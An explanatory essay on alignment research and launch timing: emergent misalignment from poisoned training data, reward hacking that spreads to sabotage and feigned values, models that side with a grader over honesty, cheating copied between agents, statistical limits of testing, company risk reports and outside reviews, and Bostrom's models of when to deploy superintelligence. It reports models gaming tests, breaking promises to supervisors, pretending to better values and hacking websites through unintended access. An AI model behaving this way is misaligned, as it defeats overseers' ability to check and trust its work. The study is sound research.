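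Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

A model whose training examples are 95 percent good isn't necessarily 95 percent friendly, because the percentage describes the examples, not the model's values. Still, these results count against a simple version of the graded view, in which 5 percent bad training makes a model behave 5 percent worse everywhere. The model may behave well in almost all situations but much worse in those that resemble the bad 5 percent. The harm depends on how often those situations arise and what the model can do in them.

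### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Betley and colleagues chose the bad behaviour themselves, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a similar fault could develop in the company's own training environments. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. They told the model about ways to cheat on programming tests, in its instructions or through invented documents, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where those tricks worked.

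Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to have better values than it did. Three measures reduced the damage: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The idea behind inoculation prompting is that a model with permission to cheat can do so without becoming a rule-breaker.

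In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models and got weaker results. They trained four models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. When the instructions described the tricks, all four learned to cheat in most runs, even though the instructions also told them not to.

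Broader misconduct was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, the model gave misaligned answers 65 percent of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but less than 6 percent of the time on each of the other tests listed. In a version of the experiment that combined documents with instructions, the largest model's average misalignment fell. The invented documents raised misalignment in two of the models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating was not the only cause.

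*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct and confirmed that inoculation prompting reduces it. A belief implanted through invented documents was meant to have the same effect but did not, even though the model seemed to have accepted it.

Inoculation has side effects too. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. But some of these models did when told never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording resembled the training instruction. Inoculation worked better, though not perfectly, when the model generated its own training examples, as it normally does in reinforcement learning.

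### Working for the grader

Emergent misalignment often shows up in a model's answers. A goal of pleasing the grader is harder to detect, because it leads to the same behavior as sharing the developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. Working with OpenAI, they used versions of its o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

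| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. On 14 programming tests, the models also became more likely during training to follow the grader's supposed taste in coding style over that of users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. Deliberately training another OpenAI model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

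The late version of o3 would look 91 percent honest to a developer whose grader rewarded honesty and 13 percent honest to one whose grader rewarded finishing the task, although the only difference in the model is what it believes about the grader. More training of the same kind may not remove the fault, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks. These results are the clearest experimental evidence that a fault can grow while ordinary behaviour looks fine. They come from versions of o3 that never had safety training, so they don't show how strong the effect was in the model OpenAI released.

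### Cheating that passes between agents

A developer who launches many copies of an AI also has to consider how the copies affect each other. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The rules forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it.

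In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent of those who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected reduced cheating, but even after an AI reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated.

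A low rate of misconduct in single agents can be misleading. If each of sixteen agents had an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 69 percent. If a careless checker had accepted the cheating and the other agents could see it, most of them might cheat too.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 percent.

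However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate dropped to 39 percent. The models' parameters never changed during these experiments, so removing the bad example from view removed most of its influence.

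One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and each time reported the faulty test instead of cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so other kinds of misconduct may spread more or less easily.

### Repairs and good habits

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and they trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on good health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the share to 0.5 percent. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to repair.

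Dubiński and colleagues tested a repair like this with their Python template. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when the template was present. That was ten times the rate without the template, but far below the 22 percent they found after mixing one part insecure code with four parts good conversation. Good examples seem to work much better after the bad ones than mixed in with them. A developer who finds a fault late can therefore still reduce it a lot, provided the model can still be trained.

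Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

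In a stricter version, the special 5 percent contained only conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a set of impossible programming tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14 to 40 percent. A model with the good traits also deteriorated less when the researchers later trained it on bad medical advice. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) likewise found that narrow training on good examples made a model safer in categories the examples didn't cover.

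These results make it less likely that developers must specify every value separately. If good traits tend to occur together, a model may acquire some that nobody thought to teach it. But a score of 40 percent is still poor, and the traits are only weakly linked. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many tests of good behaviour across OpenAI's models and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.1. A model that does well on one test may do badly on another, so it is hard to place a design on a single scale from 0 to 100 percent friendly.

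### Errors with no direction

Much of the argument about nearly Friendly AI assumes that a faulty system pursues the wrong goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent models' mistakes are. Error can come from bias, as in a clock that is always ten minutes fast, or from variance, as in a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. The researchers gave models each question at least 30 times and measured incoherence, the share of the models' error that came from variance.

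Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the less consistent its errors were. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

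If AIs fail mainly through incoherence, the worst results of strong optimisation are less likely, because an AI that changes direction at random won't keep pushing the world towards one extreme. An accident can still be irreversible, and one very bad random choice by a machine that controls a power grid could be enough to cause one. Developers also have reason to remove incoherence, since it makes models less useful. In experiments, averaging several answers reduced it, and so did giving models a larger reasoning budget.

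Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. Their findings are compatible with those of Højmark and colleagues, because a model can make erratic mistakes on hard science questions and still reliably side with its grader when the choice is easy.

### The newest models

Cheating has become much rarer in some recent models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the safety company Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a wide gap between models of the same period suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models and doesn't simply increase with capability.

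Results for a single model also vary with the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice found that Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, cheated about 30 percent of the time on a different set of tasks. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time. On one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, its rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative.

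### From correctable models to a final launch

Every repair in these experiments depended on people who could retrain the model and a model that could not stop them, so the evidence is most useful to a developer who expects to stay in control. Grace asked whether people could correct an AI's errors faster than the AI gained influence. For emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, the answer so far is yes, since about a hundred good examples undid most of the damage from thousands of bad ones. The answer is less clear for grader-seeking, because it grew during training and more training of the same kind might not reveal it.

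A superintelligence that had taken over would be in a situation that none of these models has faced. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that works for its grader has nothing to guide it when no grader is present, and after a takeover nobody would be left to grade it. The models also couldn't search for plans on the scale that the theorems about proxies assume. Gao and colleagues could follow the true score past its peak because only the quality of a chatbot's replies was at stake and they could stop at any time. These experiments can show how quickly a fault grows and how far it spreads while people can still intervene, but not whether the future would be nearly as good as the best one, or worthless, if a 95 percent design optimised it without further correction.

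## What tests can tell a developer about the last few percent

In the launch puzzle, Yudkowsky knows that his design is 95 percent friendly and that another month will take it to 97. A real developer would have to find this out by testing. If "95 percent" means that the AI behaves acceptably in 95 percent of test situations, we can calculate how many tests that would take.

### Counting failures

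It is easy to tell a 95 percent design from an 80 percent one, which takes about 75 tests of each. Telling 95 percent from 97 takes about 1,500 tests of each version. The standard formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of tests per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Typically, the old version would fail 75 tests and the new one 45.

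If each test takes one person an hour to set up and judge, 3,000 tests would take about 18 people a month. Yudkowsky might spend as long confirming his first improvement as he spent making it. Later improvements would take even more tests to confirm. He would need about 4,700 tests of each version to show that the failure rate had halved from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and about 47,000 to show that it had halved from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent.

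A developer could also mislead himself when choosing among versions. Suppose he builds 20 versions that all have a true pass rate of 95 percent, runs 1,500 tests on each and keeps the one with the best score. That score will typically be about 96 percent, because he has picked the version that got luckiest. He would need to run a fresh set of tests to find out that it is no better than the others.

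When a design passes every test, a developer can put an upper limit on its failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero, however many tests it passes. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. After 1,500 tests with no failures, that limit is 0.2 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

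Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high if people can't undo the failure. An AI that fails at that rate and makes a million important decisions after launch has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once.

Nobody can judge three million tests by hand, so the developer would need an automatic grader. If the grader wrongly failed one good answer in a thousand, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. It might also pass some real failures, which nobody would check.

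### When the tests leave something out

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the AI will meet after launch. Suppose the three million tests consist of 3,000 scenarios, each worded in a thousand ways. If the AI's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the tests provide no more evidence than 3,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

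Tests can also miss faults that appear only in rare situations. If one situation in ten million brings out a dangerous fault, three million randomly chosen tests have only a 26 percent chance of including it. An AI that makes a billion decisions after launch will meet it about a hundred times. A high pass rate doesn't rule out such a fault, just as a low training error doesn't rule out a large regret once the AI moves away from its test data.

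A developer can't safely test some situations, such as one in which the AI has a real opportunity to take over. A shop that wants to know whether a clerk would steal a million dollars learns little by leaving the clerk alone with ten dollars.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent risk that a design would seize power if it could, but would otherwise behave perfectly. A good design and a bad one would both pass every test that offers no opportunity to seize power, so even after three million passes the developer should still put the risk at 10 percent. Passing a single test that would catch a bad design half the time would lower the risk to about 5 percent. A developer therefore gains more from new kinds of test than from repeating old ones.

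Simulated launches help, but Lynch, Hughes and colleagues caution that simulations never perfectly replicate real launches and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

### Weak AIs as evidence about strong ones

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem would remain even if developers had plenty of time to experiment. They say there will unavoidably be many critical differences between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs powerful enough to be "a point of no return". They think even a mature science would struggle to handle all those differences in advance, and they call it "wildly unrealistic" to hope that today's field, which they compare to alchemy, could do so.

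Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. They guess that AI will have threshold effects, but say no important part of their case depends on this. The fictional AI in their book causes a catastrophe when it is not far beyond human ability.

A stronger AI has more ways to gain power than the smaller systems a developer has tested, and people are less able to judge its work or switch it off. But we can't tell from listing such differences how many of them would change an AI's behaviour. In experiments with flawed rewards, the true score declined predictably in Gao's chatbots but fell suddenly in some of Pan's agents. A developer who has tested only smaller systems doesn't know which pattern the next one will follow.

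### Learning by experience

Wang accepted in 2012 that nobody could guarantee an AI's safety in advance. He told Muehlhauser that claims about how an AI will behave in the world are empirical conclusions, not theorems, so evidence can support them strongly but never prove them. He thought people could no more design a "safe AI" than require parents to have a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal, and that safety would have to come mainly from education.

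One reader of the dialogue found this alarming, saying that people are terrible at educating children, who "routinely grow up to be awful people". Another replied that children on average grow up to be average people, and that an AI as good as an average person would be good enough. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. That question is a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a good upbringing under ordinary conditions is weak evidence about what someone would do with that much power. Another reader noted, in Wang's favour, that developers can control an AI's upbringing far more closely than any parent can control a child's.

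Companies now release a series of gradually stronger models and learn from each, which is closer to Wang's picture than to the launch puzzle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think the current ones have no severe hidden misalignment. But it also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

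A safe record with earlier models is useful but short. Ten models without a disaster would be compatible with a 26 percent chance of disaster for each one, even if all were equally risky. The record is stronger evidence if each model differs only slightly from the last and if people would have noticed anything that went wrong.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, the blogger thezvi pointed to a test in which the company's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times. The AI hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only when it searched its old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. At that rate of about one incident in 47,000 opportunities, a batch of 1,500 would have had only a 3 percent chance of containing one. The incidents also confirm the 2012 warning that testing an AI can turn into deploying it.

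Outsiders have found gaps in how companies monitor the AIs they use internally. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same with OpenAI's monitoring. METR's *Updates* record that both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities.

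Gradual release also makes it harder to say when a model has launched. Anthropic's report covers a model, known only as Model 2, that the company uses for its own work and doesn't plan to release. A developer that tests thoroughly before a public release may already have been relying on the model for months. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release doesn't adequately manage the risks of AI, because a model can be dangerous before it is released.

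### How developers judge readiness in 2026

When a company releases an important model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, its faults and the tests behind those findings. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute. For the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

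In a risk report, a developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. In its August report, Anthropic distinguished pervasive misalignment, which would appear in a broad range of situations, from misalignment that appears only in narrow ones. The company thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe pervasive misalignment in its models, but it was less confident about the narrow kind, which tests could plausibly miss. For each kind, it considered how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm the company's safeguards would prevent. It rated the overall risk "low" instead of "very low" because these judgements were uncertain.

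thezvi accepted many of these conclusions but doubted that narrow misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. The narrow situation might be one in which the AI has a lot to gain. GPT-4o's behaviour after training on poisoned recipes is a small example of the problem, since the model looked fine until somebody mentioned fishing.

An outside review based only on a company's own report can find mistakes in the company's reasoning, but not faults in the AI that the company has missed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) took this approach for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed that section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

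An earlier review found that a company can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The models were already too capable for most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 people in a random sample answer no, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues might answer yes. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

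### METR's review of the August report

By August, Anthropic had to judge whether it had crossed a threshold it had set for itself. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI. The threshold measures research speed rather than an AI's values, but a company judging whether a design is good enough to launch would face similar difficulties.

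METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's report understated how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with what METR disclosed about the private one. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested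 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

More measurement didn't settle whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores up to October put the pace at about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. If a developer's design scores 95 percent and the developer believes the threshold for a safe launch is near 97, the range of estimates could easily include both.

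Most readers can't check METR's judgement. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

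Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Earlier that week, the company had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

METR published its review nearly four months after the date the August report covered, and by then it had evaluated two newer Anthropic models. At twice the old pace, a company makes almost eight months' worth of progress in that time. In the launch puzzle, Yudkowsky has one month before Goertzel launches.

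## When to stop refining if no rival is close

Without Goertzel in the launch puzzle, Yudkowsky could refine his design for as long as he liked. But while he waited, people whom the AI could have saved would die, and some other disaster might strike before he launched it. If "95 percent friendly" means that his design has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at launch, he has to decide when reducing that risk further is no longer worth the delay.

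### The stopping rule

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Let a successful launch today be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. The present risk of catastrophe is p, another month of refinement would lower it to q, and a month's delay destroys a share c of the value. Launching now is worth 1 − p on average, and launching next month is worth (1 − c) × (1 − q). Waiting is better when:

p − q > c × (1 − q)

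The left side is the fall in risk, and the right side is the loss from delay multiplied by the chance that the later launch succeeds, because delaying a catastrophe counts as no loss on this scale.

Suppose each month of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and each month of delay costs 0.5 percent of the value:

| Months of refinement so far | Risk | Fall in risk from another month | Cost of another month |
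|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4.00% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3.20% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.05% | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The developer should launch after four months, with a 2 percent risk remaining. By then the expected value has risen from 95 to 96 percent of what a perfectly safe launch today would achieve.

Looking one month ahead is enough here because each month helps less than the one before. But on the threshold view with a margin of one point, only Yudkowsky's second month of work helps, so he has to compare all the possible launch dates.

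### The 97 percent figure

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He thinks building it is like a heart patient's decision about whether to have a dangerous operation, rather than like Russian roulette, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will die within decades.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below 97 percent.

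That limit falls to 33 percent if success adds only 20 years to people's lives. The limit also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. Bostrom uses a 3 percent yearly discount in many of his later calculations. At that rate, the long life is worth about 33 present years and the ordinary one about 18, so the limit is 44 percent.

Bostrom told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable". He meant only that, under these assumptions, a launch with any smaller risk would increase life expectancy.

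### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the developer choose a date. People die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety work removes a fraction g of whatever remains each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), life expectancy for a launch after t years is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

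The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already at or below p*, the developer should launch immediately. Otherwise the best wait is ln(p₀/p*) ÷ r years.

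Take a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year. Then r is 0.105 and p* is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6 percent. The risk takes 0.67 years to fall that far, which matches the 8.1 months in Bostrom's table. The same formulas give these results for two other starting risks:

| Remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 5% |
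|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | None |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 6.8 months |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 8.2 months |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months | 5.9 months |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, while progress in between favours the longest waits. When progress is slow, a year's wait removes little risk while 2.5 percent of people die. When it is fast, hardly any risk is left after a short wait.

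The second row is a case that a reader raised in the comments. Starting from a 50 percent risk with 5 percent yearly progress, the model's best launch comes when the risk is still 32 percent, and life expectancy is then 774 years. The formulas confirm both numbers. The reader found it horrifying to launch at that point when a few more decades would bring the risk close to zero. (The same reader found a mistake in Bostrom's table, which gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress. It should be 31.4.)

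In this model, waiting longer doesn't help people alive today because so many of them would die first. Someone alive today has a 50 percent chance of reaching a successful launch if it happens now, 55 percent if it happens in 8.8 years, and 34 percent if it happens in 40 years, when 63 percent of those now alive would be dead. For humanity as a whole, however, the 40-year wait cuts the risk of extinction from 32 percent to 6 percent.

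A 95 percent design belongs in the last column. With a 5 percent risk, the developer should wait only if refinement removes at least 37 percent of the remaining risk each year. Yudkowsky expects to remove all of it in two months, so he should wait. In this model, eliminating a 5 percent risk is worth a delay of up to about two years.

The model probably overestimates the harm from short delays. It uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people is only about 0.8 percent a year. Most people now alive are young enough that their deaths are decades away, and a constant death rate places many of those deaths too early. At 0.8 percent, a developer facing a 5 percent risk should wait if refinement removes at least 13 percent of that risk a year, rather than 37 percent.

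Another reader worried that the model would give the same delay every time somebody ran it, so the launch would never come. That doesn't happen if safety work succeeds, because each year of it lowers the starting risk and shortens the remaining wait by a year. Bostrom describes a likelier route to endless delay, in which the people in charge are healthy enough to prefer waiting and are always replaced by successors in the same position.

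The best launch date differs from person to person. With 10 percent yearly progress, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 48 percent for someone with ten years to live and 13 percent for someone with sixty. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would move the launch earlier, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

He also tried a version in which life after the launch is twice as good, future years are discounted at 3 percent, and each extra year of life adds less than the last. With a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the wait is 8.4 years instead of 9.4. A design with a 5 percent risk and the same rate of progress should still be launched immediately.

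### Reach capability quickly, then pause

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

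In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available but nobody has deployed it widely. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, the length of the first phase. In that time the risk falls by 1.5 points, while 0.75 percent of people die. Another year would lower the risk by only 0.9 points, while about 2.5 percent of people would die. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years.

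Bostrom also let the decision-maker speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety improves by 5 percent a year in the meantime. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with the first half of that advice. It compares doing safety research early with postponing it until models are stronger, assuming the same development path afterwards. Postponing can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early knowledge would have lost value, for example because half of it stops applying with each step up in capability. Even then it may not be better, because the developer has less protection in the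 meantime.

Bostrom's phases include the gain in productivity but not the fading. In his model, extra years of early research can only make the eventual launch safer, so his case for hurrying depends on the deaths and lost time during those years. A developer who cares mainly about humanity's survival has much less reason to hurry towards AGI, but still has a good reason to pause once it exists.

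If tests can reveal how risky the system is, the developer needs a policy for deciding when to launch based on the results, instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario above, when the developer is initially unsure of the risk, adding tests to Bostrom's model delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. With somewhat faster progress in the third phase, tests make the launch about two years earlier, because good results make the developer confident enough to stop waiting.

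A real pause could also go badly. Bostrom worries that if one comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A temporary ban might become permanent, or computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Counting future generations

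Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of our supercluster of galaxies by more than ten million years. He estimated that every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny share of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, for example, ten million years is 1 percent of it.

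The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom already wrote that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against that of those people dying of old age. The 2026 models quantify that tradeoff.

Between these positions is a minimalist model from 2021, which Bostrom cites. It counts only humanity's chance of surviving to a good future, so waiting is costly because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might cause extinction first. If that danger is c per year, the developer should launch when the risk from the AI falls to c ÷ (c + r). The following table applies this rule to a design with a 5 percent risk and safety progress of 10 percent a year. The first row uses Bostrom's 2026 formula, and the last treats a year's delay as the loss of one year out of a billion:

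| What delay costs | Loss per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | None |
| Extinction from other causes | 1% | 9% | None |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.3% | 2.8% | 6 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 16 years |
| Lost time in a billion-year future | One billionth | About 1 in 100 million | 147 years |

Accepting a risk of a few percent can therefore be reasonable even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, if the world is dangerous enough without the AI. The last row assumes that other dangers are negligible and that researchers can keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for 150 years, which is very optimistic.

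### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's 2026 paper alarming. He accused Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. In his view, readers will conclude that rushing is wise, while Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a misaligned AI might leave no time to publish a follow-up.

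Jan Kulveit raised a similar worry in the comments, and also objected that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as good lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue matters, but said it belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He doesn't endorse considering only existing people as a complete view, but thinks it is useful to study one part of ethics at a time.

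Another commenter, habryka, thought this part was not worth studying on its own. In habryka's view, earlier generations who followed the same reasoning would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. But habryka thought this comparison missed the point, because people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction.

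In one reader's calculation, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching after eight months then gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up 10 percent of that for the sake of future generations, they can wait 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6. The same sacrifice delays the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table. Even a modest concern for the future therefore changes his advice to launch early.

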